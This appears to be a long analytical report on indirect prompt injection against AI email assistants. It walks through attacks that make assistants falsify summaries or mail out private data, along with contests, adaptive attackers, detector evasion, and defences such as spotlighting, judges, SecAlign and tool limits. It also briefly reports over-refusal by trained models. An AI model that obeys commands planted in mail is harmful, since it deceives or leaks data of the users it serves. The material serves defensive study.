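These accounts are evidence that criminals are sending embedded commands by email. In the best-described campaign, the command was meant to mislead the reader. None of the accounts gives enough detail to confirm that mail or files were stolen through an assistant.

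### A false summary without a leak

In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested how well a false summary can work. He works for Forcepoint, which also sells protection. He built a simple email summariser using Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave it two versions of an email about an invoice. They looked almost identical to a reader, but one contained an embedded command.

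He decided in advance what would count as success, then ran each version ten times. All ten summaries of the clean email gave the correct deadline, while all ten of the other email gave a false date and an amount more than five times the real one. None of the false summaries mentioned that the email contained conflicting information, so the reader had no reason to check.

As in the earlier example of the wrong account number, no private data left the mailbox, so controls on outgoing data would not have helped. Opening the original email would show the correct figures, but people use summaries to avoid reading the originals.

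Gibney's ten out of ten is closer to one result repeated than to ten separate tests, because he used one message and one model, and set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. He also left out every recommended safeguard, and calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system. His test shows that the harm is possible and hard for a reader to notice, but not how often a commercial assistant would make the same mistake.

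### Why "no known exploitation" is weak evidence

Vendors often say they know of no malicious use of a flaw. Such statements can be honest but are weak evidence that no attack happened, because a victim may have nothing to report. In the Superhuman attack, the user never had to open the stranger's message. Slack AI cited the victim's own message, and Codex did not show the email text it was reviewing. A person whose data leaked in one of these ways might have noticed only a slightly strange answer.

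Her employer might not have noticed either. The Superhuman data went to a Google address and the Cowork file to Anthropic, and a company that uses those services sees traffic to both every day. The attacks did leave traces, but someone had to know to look for them. PromptArmor found the leaked emails in the Superhuman user's network records, and a Cowork user could have expanded a panel to see the command that uploaded her file. When an attack runs on the vendor's own servers, as some of the Copilot attacks did, the vendor may hold the only useful records.

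The absence of reports is stronger evidence that no thefts have happened if people would be likely to notice one. As an invented example, suppose criminals had carried out ten thefts, and each had a 5% chance of coming to light, independently of the others. The chance that none would come to light is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If each theft had a 50% chance of coming to light, that figure would be only about 0.1%.

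A day after PromptArmor's publication and a week after the first report, Slack said that it had no evidence of unauthorised access "at this time". That left little time to search for an attack designed to look like an ordinary question and answer, and Slack's wording suggests that it knew this.

It doesn't follow that many thefts have gone unnoticed. Stolen passwords and payment details tend to cause visible trouble when criminals use them, even if the victim can't tell how they were stolen. Criminals also have easier methods that work. The campaign Barracuda found still relied on an attachment and a careless click. An attacker who could reliably steal a mailbox's contents through its assistant would have little reason to rely on those.

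Security companies and vendors have opposing commercial interests, and each sees only part of what happens. An email security company can find a malicious message as it arrives but usually can't see what the recipient's assistant does with it. The assistant's vendor can more easily link the message to what the assistant did afterwards, if it keeps records of both.

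## Filters that look for commands in incoming mail

Mail services have checked incoming messages for spam and phishing for years, and some now look for embedded commands too. Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365, its security service for business mail, would treat any prompt injection it found as phishing and quarantine the message before AI tools could process it. Microsoft planned a preview for July 2026 and moved the general release from September to October.

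A filter's recall is the share of attacks it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. Many filters give each message a score and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless mail. Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a filter that flagged every message would have a recall of 100%.

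Ordinary work mail is full of requests, so a filter has to distinguish a manager's request to an office worker from a stranger's request to the worker's AI assistant.

### Marking outside text

Spotlighting uses software to change how outside text looks before the model receives it, and the developer instructs the model never to follow commands in text altered this way. It is not strictly a filter, because it lets every message through. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried three versions at Microsoft in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The simplest puts a marker before and after the text. Another repeats a marker throughout the text, for example between words. The third converts the text into a standard computer encoding that a capable model can still read.

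The tests used 1,000 documents, each with a planted command to reply with a particular word. Without protection, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed in more than half of the summarising tests. Markers at the start and end of the document roughly halved that rate, markers throughout the text cut it to 3.1%, and encoding the text cut it to zero. Markers throughout the text did not reduce the model's scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at them, though GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

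Those models are now several generations old, and the planted commands were simple and not adapted to the defence. Hines and colleagues did not claim that spotlighting was secure, and compared it to old telephone networks. Those networks sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices but at different frequencies. This prevented accidental interference, but people who learned to imitate the tones could make free calls. Telephone companies later moved the control signals to a separate channel, but current language models have no separate channel for instructions.

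Google tried spotlighting on email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it roughly doubles the number of tokens in the marked text, and that it works mainly by breaking up the phrases that would otherwise trigger an attack. If that is how it works, the markers may do less to help a model track where text came from than Hines and colleagues hoped.

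### Three kinds of detector

A text classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It is fast and costs little to run, and a company can add it without changing the assistant. It usually receives only the message, not the user's request.

A model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to decide whether a message contains a command for the assistant. It can consider whom a request is addressed to, which a classifier may not be able to do. But it costs more to run than a classifier, and because it reads the stranger's text, the stranger can try to mislead it too.

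TaskTracker checks for changes in a model's internal state rather than for suspicious wording in the message. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) recorded that state after the model had read the user's request alone, and again after it had read the request with the outside text. They trained a simple probe, like those in the role confusion study, to detect from the difference between the two whether the text contained a planted task. If the office worker asks for a summary, an ordinary invoice should leave the model's state close to what it was after the request alone, while an embedded command should shift it.

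In Abdelnabi and colleagues' tests on six open models, the probe scored a text with a planted task higher than a clean one at least 99% of the time. Its training included only harmless planted tasks, but it also recognised malicious ones. It detected planted tasks about equally well whether or not the model went on to obey them, so it shows that a model has registered a command but does not predict what the model will do. The researchers could not say what the probe responds to, which might be a change in the meaning of the task or only a change in the structure of the text.

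Only the maker of a closed model can run TaskTracker on it, as with the earlier probes. Other companies can instead run TaskTracker on an open model that reads the same mail.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

A public contest tested all four defences against people trying to beat them. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's two phases, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and from March to April 2025. The organisers, most of them at Microsoft, attracted 839 participants, who made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 distinct prompts.

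Each participant played the stranger and wrote an email to a simulated assistant, whose mailbox held invented messages. A simulated user then made a fixed request that never involved sending anything. To succeed, the participant's email had to reach the model, avoid detection, and make the assistant call its sending tool with the right address and the right content. There were four levels:

- **Level 1:** The user asked for a summary of the two latest messages, one of which was the participant's.
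- **Level 2:** The user asked for a summary of the ten latest messages, with the participant's in the middle.
- **Level 3:** The user asked about a project, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant messages. The participant's email had to be among them.
- **Level 4:** The user asked about a budget, with the same kind of search. The participant had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from another message.

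Only the fourth level involved a leak. At the other levels, the attacker had to make the assistant send a fixed word to a fixed address, which showed that a stranger could control the sending tool but revealed no private data.

In the first phase, the organisers combined the four levels with two models, GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's open Phi-3, and with five set-ups: spotlighting, Microsoft's Prompt Shield classifier, a model judge, TaskTracker, and all four combined. Participants knew which defence they faced and broadly how it worked. After each attempt they learned which stages their email had passed, and failed attempts carried no penalty. They could not see the assistant's answers or its exact instructions.

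### From 371,000 submissions to 3,000 successes

The first phase drew about 371,000 submissions. The assistant retrieved the email in 362,000 cases, and in 180,000 of those no detector flagged it. Only 7,200 of these undetected emails made the assistant call the sending tool. The address was right in 6,100 cases, and both the address and the content were right in 3,000, or about 0.8% of all submissions.

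The organisers also recorded what the assistant did with the emails that a detector had flagged:

| | Undetected | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that reached the model | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Triggered the sending tool | 7,200 (4%) | 34,000 (19%) |
| Had the right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Had the right content as well | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

Without the detectors, about 24,400 submissions would have succeeded. The detectors flagged 88% of them.

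Detected emails triggered the tool almost five times as often as undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues think this reflects a trade-off between avoiding detection and achieving the goal. That is plausible, because a command vague enough to pass a filter may also be too vague for the assistant to act on.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The spotlighting set-up had no detector, so every submission to it counted as undetected. With spotlighting, Phi-3 hardly ever carried out an attack when it had ten messages to read, possibly because it could not handle the formatting. Participants also sent some harmless emails to see how a detector would react, and these would trigger neither the detector nor the tool. The spotlighting results and the harmless emails would both lower tool use among undetected emails, even if evading a detector did not make an attack less likely to work. The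 contest therefore supports the idea that evasion makes attacks less effective, but it does not measure by how much.

### How the filters compared

After the contest, the organisers reran the detectors on every distinct email that triggered the sending tool, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. They also counted how many teams beat each defence at level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, and how many failed attempts successful teams needed on average across all levels. They then ran the detectors on 1,000 real emails from staff at Enron, a former energy company whose mail is public.

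| Defence | Recall, phase one | Recall, phase two | Teams that beat it | Failed attempts before first success | False positives on real mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60–68% | 43–49% | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | – | – | 53% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 76–95% | 90–99.8% | 44% | 159 | 4.0–5.7% |
| Model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 32% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All combined | 99.8% | – | 17% | – | 10.0% |

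Each range covers different versions of a detector. Spotlighting has no recall figure because it does not flag anything, and the combined recall leaves it out, although teams that attacked the full set-up had to get past it too. A few very persistent teams pushed up the average numbers of attempts. The organisers may have used stricter thresholds for the classifier and TaskTracker when they measured recall than they used on the Enron mail, so the recall and Enron columns may not describe the same setting.

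The text classifier caught the smallest share of attacks, but it raised no false alarms on the Enron mail. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute its misses to attacks that read like normal work email. TaskTracker improved when it used newer models. The judge caught nearly all the attacks in the first phase but cost more to run.

How well spotlighting works depends heavily on the attacker. It had held the success rate of simple, fixed commands against GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 3%, but more than half of the teams beat it when they knew about it and could keep trying.

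For the second phase, the organisers kept only the first two levels and used what they had learned to strengthen the system. They updated the classifier and TaskTracker, rewrote the judge's instructions, added warnings to the assistant's own instructions, cleaned the incoming text, and blocked emails that closely resembled attacks from the first phase. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) analysed the contest's data independently in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* and found that 0.34% of the 90,916 submissions in this phase fully succeeded, down from 0.81%. Nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were in place.

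The contest results don't show which changes helped, because so many were made at once. The attacks changed too, and the classifier's recall fell by almost 20 percentage points on the new emails, which suggests that participants had become better at avoiding it.

### A rate per message and a rate per attacker

The judge caught 99.4% of attacks, yet almost a third of the teams that tried to beat it at level 4 succeeded. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of attacks and the second is a share of teams.

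Suppose ten teams each send 100 emails, and only the last email from each team works. The success rate is 1% per email but 100% per team. The per-email rate falls when a team experiments a lot and rises when a team reuses a working email on other levels. The per-team rate counts each team once, however many emails it sent.

A rate per submission helps a company estimate how many malicious emails will get through if attackers don't adapt to its defences. A rate per team is closer to the risk from an attacker who targets that company and keeps trying. Small gaps in a filter matter much more against this kind of attacker. If a judge missed 0.6% of attacks and each attempt were independent, someone making 500 attempts would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.994^500) of getting at least one past it. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failure. An email that gets past the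 judge may also fail to make the assistant send anything.

Combining filters can also be worthwhile even when it barely improves recall. Adding the other detectors to the judge caught only about 100 more of the 25,323 attacks, but just 17% of teams beat the full set-up, compared with 32% for the judge alone. An attacker who has found a way past one filter may have to start again when there are several.

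Neither rate measures the danger to a real mailbox. Participants received feedback that an outside attacker would not normally get, and hundreds of odd emails to one employee would attract attention. But an attacker can practise on his own account with the same product. The team figures also cover only teams that chose to attempt a given level, and those teams may have been better than average.

### The same emails on newer models

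The organisers later replayed attacks from the contest on models it had not included, and counted how often the assistant called the sending tool without permission. GPT-4o did so for 58% of the emails, GPT-5 mini for 47%, and GPT-5, set to reason at length, for about 23%.

These rates measure how well the models themselves resist the attacks. They are not comparable with the 0.8% from the contest, which includes emails that the search never found, that a detector stopped or that participants sent as experiments. All three models have since been replaced, but the results are still a useful check on other tests from the time. Earlier collections of attacks against agents mostly filled in a small number of templates. GPT-5 had an attack success rate of at most 0.2% on those, but did far worse against emails written by hundreds of people.

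Nobody had adapted the replayed emails to the newer models. The organisers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails based on patterns in the successful ones. Without further refinement, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

### Why a small false positive rate is a large problem

When attacks are rare, a filter that wrongly flags just 1% of harmless mail produces mostly false alarms. If 1 message in 10,000 contains an attack, the filter flags about 100 of the other 9,999. Even if it catches every attack, the company gets about 100 false alarms for each real one.

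Let *p* be the share of messages that are attacks, *r* the filter's recall and *f* its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.0001, *r* = 0.994 and *f* = 0.01, this is just under 1%. Only a lower false positive rate would raise it substantially, because recall is already close to its maximum of 1.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that watches computer networks for intruders. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He calculated that, on a small network, the software could raise at most about one false alarm per 100,000 events if most of its alarms were to be real. He believed that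 staff who mostly saw false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

Most of the detectors had false-alarm rates above 1% on the Enron emails. At the judge's rate of 5.0%, the company in the example would get about 500 false alarms per attack, and at the combined rate of 10.0% it would get about 1,000. Abdelnabi and colleagues say the combined rate would be too high for real use without further adjustment. The text classifier raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but a sample of 1,000 emails cannot rule out a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 30 false alarms per attack.

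If the office worker's employer receives 100,000 messages a day, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, checking them would take more than 33 hours of work a day. The figure of 1 attack in 10,000 is an assumption, and a company under heavy attack would have a higher ratio of real alarms to false ones.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens to the message. If the software only keeps it out of the assistant's context, the office worker can still open the supplier's invoice herself, although her summary will not mention it. If the software quarantines the message, as Microsoft's service does, she may not know that it arrived. False alarms also become more likely when an assistant reads several messages at once. The judge in the contest had instructions to flag the whole batch if any email in it looked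 suspicious. If it had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless email, independently of the others, it would block a summary of ten harmless emails about 40% of the time.

Researchers have therefore started to set a low false positive rate and measure how many attacks a filter still catches. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) used a rate of 0.1%. Its classifier caught 65.3% of attacks in the paper's test collection, while Meta's PromptGuard, the best earlier classifier, caught 9.4%. If 1 in 10,000 messages were an attack, the PromptShield classifier would miss about a third of the attacks and raise about 15 false alarms for each one it caught, which a security team could perhaps manage.

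### Good scores often fail to carry over

Published scores can be a poor guide to how well a filter will work on a company's own mail. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen text detectors on three public collections of attacks, allowing each a 1% false positive rate. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted commands, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Across all fifteen detectors, rank on BIPIA did not predict rank on AgentDojo.

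PIGuard's training data explains much of this, since it included 1,116 full examples from BIPIA. In a simulation of customer service, PIGuard caught 52.1% of attacks whose text was in its training data and 55.8% of attacks whose text was not, so it had not simply memorised the wording. Liu concludes that a detector works on text that has the same form as its training examples. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on the kind of text agents read, did best on both agent collections, catching 82.2% and 100% of attacks with almost no false alarms, but it caught only 37.7% on BIPIA.

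False alarms depend on the form of the text too. A detector from the company ProtectAI flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails, but 30.1% of the harmless records that tools returned to agents in AgentDojo. These false alarms would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks. *PIShield* (2025) found extremely high false positive rates for TaskTracker and two other detectors on long texts. That paper was promoting a rival detector, and TaskTracker did much better on the Enron emails, but long email threads and attached reports would be worth testing separately.

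Attacks also change over time. Hashmi and colleagues trained a simple word-based detector to predict which contest emails would trigger the sending tool. They measured its performance with F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real and runs from 0 to 1. The detector scored 0.527 when they mixed emails from both phases and split them at random into training and test sets, but only 0.077 when they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second, as a company facing new attacks would have to do. A more capable detector might have lost less, but a random split would still overstate how well it handles new attacks.

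Training a detector on more varied harmless examples can reduce false alarms. The same researchers trained a detector on attacks and ordinary text, then tested it on harmless sentences containing words that often appear in attacks. It wrongly flagged 65.2% of them, but the rate fell to 0.6% after they added similar sentences to the training data. The detector became only slightly worse at recognising attacks in BIPIA. The added sentences came from the same small collection as the test sentences, so the improvement on a company's own mail would probably be smaller.

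A filter can also miss an attack because its designers were looking for a different kind of harm. Liu tested a small model as a judge, asking it whether a text tried to make the assistant take an action the user had not requested. On BIPIA, it caught more than 60% of the attacks that planted harmful code, but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Most attacks in this second group changed the form of the answer without falsifying facts. Even so, a judge with those instructions might let through a message like the ones Barracuda found, which asked only for a more favourable summary.

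## How well trained models resist

If a filter misses a hidden command, the model has to ignore it. Companies train for this by showing a model many embedded commands, each with the right response. Models have become much better at ignoring such commands since 2024, but an attack success rate means little unless we know how many attempts the attacker had.

### Learning to rank sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the developer's instructions first, the user's second and anything in a tool result last. The training examples taught the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with those above them, and to answer as if conflicting ones were not there.

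The researchers treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as a conflict. This works well for summaries, because the office worker should get the same answer she would have received without the stranger's command. It works less well when she then tells the assistant to do what her manager asks, because the instruction she has just approved is in a tool result.

After training, the model resisted attacks better, including jailbreaks, which the training had not covered. It also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

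SecAlign, a method that Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) describe in a paper of the same name, also shows the model what it should not do. Each training example has four parts:

- **The user's request:** summarise this invoice.
- **The outside text:** the invoice, with an added sentence that asks for something unrelated, such as a poem.
- **The preferred answer:** a summary of the invoice.
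- **The rejected answer:** a poem.

The added request and the rejected answer in such examples can both come from another entry in an ordinary training set, so nobody has to write attacks or grade answers by hand.

Training then makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Let *P* be the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and *P*₀ the probability that the original model gave to it. The method calculates a margin

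*m* = log[*P*(preferred) / *P*₀(preferred)] − log[*P*(rejected) / *P*₀(rejected)]

and adjusts the model to reduce the loss −log σ(β*m*). Here σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If training doubles the probability of the summary and halves that of the poem, *m* rises from 0 to log 4, or about 1.39, and the loss falls.

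Chen and colleagues reported that SecAlign cut attack success rates to below 10%, even for attacks much more sophisticated than those in its training, with little effect on the models' general usefulness. This does not show that the models learned to track where each request came from. A model could do well on many such examples by favouring whichever request came first, a shortcut similar to one that Wang, Jiang and colleagues found in models trained to separate roles.

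### Google's test with the last email

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test that is almost the same as the office worker's situation. In the test, an agent can fetch and send email for a user. The agent receives an invented conversation in which the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport or social security number. The user then asks for a summary of the last email, which the attacker wrote.

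The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private detail to the attacker's address, and fails if the agent only summarises the email. Google tests each malicious email on many conversations that the attacker has not seen. A successful email therefore has to make the agent find whatever is private in the conversation and send it. This is harder than making an agent send a fixed word, which was all that three of the four levels in the LLMail-Inject contest required.

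Google uses programs to write these emails. A program drafts an email, observes how the agent responds, and revises it until it works. Some of the programs also receive the model's own probabilities, which show how close an attempt came to working. An outsider would not normally have those for a commercial assistant. Another program sees only the model's text output. Google made the attacks as strong as it could because, as it points out, testing with weak attacks reveals little about how vulnerable a system is.

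Google DeepMind (2025) then fine-tuned Gemini on a large set of realistic scenarios containing automatically generated commands to reveal sensitive information, teaching it to ignore the commands and carry out the user's original request. The company says this had no significant effect on Gemini's performance at normal tasks.

In the email scenario, one of the adaptive attacks extracted the private detail 99.8% of the time from Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time from Gemini 2.5, SecurityWeek reports. The attack used only the model's output, not inside information. The two models probably differed in more than this training, so it may not account for the whole drop. Google has since replaced both models.

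Google also tested defences from other researchers. According to SecurityBrief, these greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but did less well against attacks that adapted to them. In June 2025, Google described training as one layer of protection among several. In a later post, it said it was still searching for new attacks on its office products, using its own staff and outside programmes.

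### Six thousand emails to one assistant

Google's figures come from simulations. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an experiment with a real inbox. Fernando Irarrázaval set up a website, hackmyclaw.com, that invited anyone to email his assistant, Fiu, and try to make it reveal the contents of a file called secrets.env. Fiu was an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

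After the site reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails. They posed as administrators, invented emergencies and audits, and wrote in several languages, but the file never leaked.

Fiu's only special protection was a few lines of instructions. They said that nothing in an email should make it reveal the file or any other credentials, run commands, change its own files or send data outside. Irarrázaval saw in the model's reasoning that it kept referring back to these lines. He became less worried about prompt injection, though he still wouldn't trust an agent with unlimited permissions.

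This evidence is encouraging, and unusual because so many strangers attacked a working assistant by ordinary email. But several features of the experiment made the attacks easier for Fiu to resist than they would be for the office worker's assistant.

Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to reply to emails, because answering thousands would have cost too much. Fiu could still reply, so an attacker had to persuade it to break both that instruction and the rule about the file. Participants also learned very little from a failed attempt. Irarrázaval thinks an exchange of 20 emails would be more dangerous than 20 separate ones, and says he would let Fiu answer everything if he could afford it.

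The target was also obviously a secret from its name, and the instructions mentioned it by name. The office worker's budget has no such label, and she may want her assistant to send it to finance that afternoon. The models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested were much less likely to leak passwords than home addresses, which suggests that success in protecting a file of secrets may not carry over to ordinary business information.

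Fiu processed emails in batches at first, and when a batch began with obvious attacks, it treated the later emails with more suspicion. Irarrázaval then changed the software so that Fiu handled each email in a fresh context. Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. When someone congratulated it on its popularity, it warned that the compliment might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information.

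An assistant in that state might keep a secret by distrusting everyone. Fiu leaked nothing during the experiment, but an assistant that ignored all its mail would have had the same result. Irarrázaval did not report how well Fiu handled honest requests during that time, so we don't know how often it mistook them for attacks.

Claude Opus 4.6 did less well in Niu and colleagues' document tests on OpenClaw, though most of those tests did not involve a leak. An honest user had asked the agent to read each document and act on it, so the agent could not treat the whole text as suspect.

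### What zero out of 6,000 can show

The success rate could be above zero even if every email in a run fails. If each email independently has the same chance *p* of extracting the secret, the chance that all 6,000 fail is (1 − *p*)^6000.

If *p* were 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, this would be about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean run even less likely, so 0.05% is roughly the highest rate that fits the result by the usual statistical standard. The true rate could be far lower. But if it were 0.05%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 further emails would succeed is

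1 − 0.9995^1000 ≈ 39%.

So even under generous assumptions, the experiment cannot exclude a fairly good chance of success for someone prepared to send 1,000 emails.

Those assumptions do not hold. The emails came from about 2,000 people, and one of them sent 20 variations in four minutes. If the first variation failed, the others probably would too, so we learn little more from all 20 than from one. If we count each person as a single attempt, there were about 2,000 attempts, and the highest success rate that fits the result is about 0.15%. At that rate, at least one of 1,000 independent attempts would succeed about 78% of the time.

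After several obvious attacks in a batch, the assistant was warier of the next email than it would have been in an ordinary inbox, so that email's failure is weaker evidence that it would have failed alone.

There is also no reason to think every email had the same chance of working. The rate describes the average email these people sent, but a company needs to worry about the best email anyone could write. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 person in 10,000 could write an email that worked every time. A crowd of 2,000 would include no such person about 82% of the time (0.9999^2000), and the experiment would then end without a leak even though the assistant was defenceless against that person's email.

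The calculation underestimates the risk from attackers who learn from their failures, because each attempt is then more likely to succeed than the last. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker, for example, rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 until it could revise its messages.

### Figures for newer models

Model makers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The following figures come from 2026:

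| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | Rate per attempt | 0.21% |
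| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 15 | 8.5% |

The Claude figures, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card of February 2026, are for the same model that protected Fiu's file. It resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but most attacks eventually succeeded when it worked through a graphical interface. A single score for a model can therefore hide big differences between its uses, and neither of these settings is quite the same as a mail assistant's.

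These figures also show that real attempts are far from independent. If each had independently succeeded 17.8% of the time, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% on the eighth attempt, but it took 200 attempts to get there. Some scenarios must have been easy to attack, while others resisted almost indefinitely. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would have greatly overstated the danger in this case, though the clean run of 6,000 may understate it.

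The GPT figures come from two kinds of test. For the first, OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests, and that it needed a way to find weaknesses faster than people could. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacking model improves by competing against a defending one.

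TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, in which the command arrives in content such as an email or web page, succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. It was evidently much easier to teach the model to rank the developer above the user than to ignore commands in a tool result. TechRepublic cautions that these rates come from OpenAI's test environments and are not the odds of a breach in a real product.

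OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21% was about an eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 55 attempts would have given the same chance.

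OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker using the GPT-Red approach, then tested it with GPT-Red's attacks. The result may therefore partly reflect familiarity with that attacker's style.

The outside test used 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, selected from its contests in early 2026. The attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools, and their goals ranged from stealing data to destroying it or making unauthorised payments. OpenAI ran the test on a version of the model with safeguards enabled. The 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work, averaged over the scenarios. It is not a success rate per email, nor is it a leak rate, since some attacks had other goals.

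That average is consistent with very different situations. At one extreme, attacks might always succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of the scenarios and never succeed in the rest, so extra attempts would gain the attacker nothing. At the other, each attempt might have the same chance of about 0.6% in every scenario, so an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. The Claude results suggest that the truth is usually between the two. A buyer would learn more from a curve showing the success rate up to several hundred attempts than from the rate at 15.

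Anthropic's recent summaries are less specific. In June 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, states that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

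Matching Opus 5 is only partly reassuring, because Opus 5 did poorly in Edelman and colleagues' tests. Those tests focused on impersonation, while a system card usually averages results over many kinds of attack, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use attacks written in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead designed attacks around 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

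The 12 defences that were beaten included a model that Meta had trained with a version of SecAlign, as well as filters and ways of marking outside text. Training therefore did not make the model immune. Human attackers in a contest with prize money also beat every defence they faced.

This is compatible with Irarrázaval's 6,000 failed attacks because the two studies measured different things. Nasr and colleagues knew how each defence worked, could see the results of their attempts and put a lot of effort into beating one system at a time. Most of Fiu's attackers sent a few emails and heard nothing back. The models also differed, and a defence that fails on a small open model might still add some protection to a much stronger one.

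The 2025 finding does not necessarily apply to GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI trained the model against an attacker that adapts. This approach is sensible and probably accounts for much of the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Gray Swan attacks date from no later than April 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra came out, so nobody could have designed them to beat it. Earlier models that did well on standard tests have lost much of that advantage against new attacks, as GPT-5 did when researchers replayed the LLMail-Inject emails.

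A more demanding test would give skilled people several hundred attempts to extract private data from the finished mail assistant, with feedback after each one. It would measure how often they succeeded and how often the assistant still completed legitimate requests from the same mailbox.

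## Limiting what the assistant can reach and send

Filters miss some embedded commands, and even well-trained models obey some of those. A designer can assume this will happen and build the assistant so that an obeyed command does little damage.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends this approach. Writing for the NCSC, David C says prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, because a language model, unlike a database, can't receive commands separately from data. He advises developers to rely mainly on ordinary software rules that limit what the system can do, and to plan for an attacker who can directly use the assistant's tools. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also treats prompt injection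 as a weakness that agents inherit from their underlying models.

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The stranger can't search the office worker's mailbox or send mail in her name, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while his message is in its context. Most restrictions in use are looser than this rule, which, taken literally, would protect a summary but rule out most other work in a mailbox, because nearly every task there involves somebody else's text.

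### Removing tools

Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes software that connects AI assistants to a Proton mail account, and the limits of that software. The software has three settings. One gives the assistant no tool that can change mail or files. Another lets it file, label and draft messages but leaves out the five tools that send them. The third gives it all the tools.

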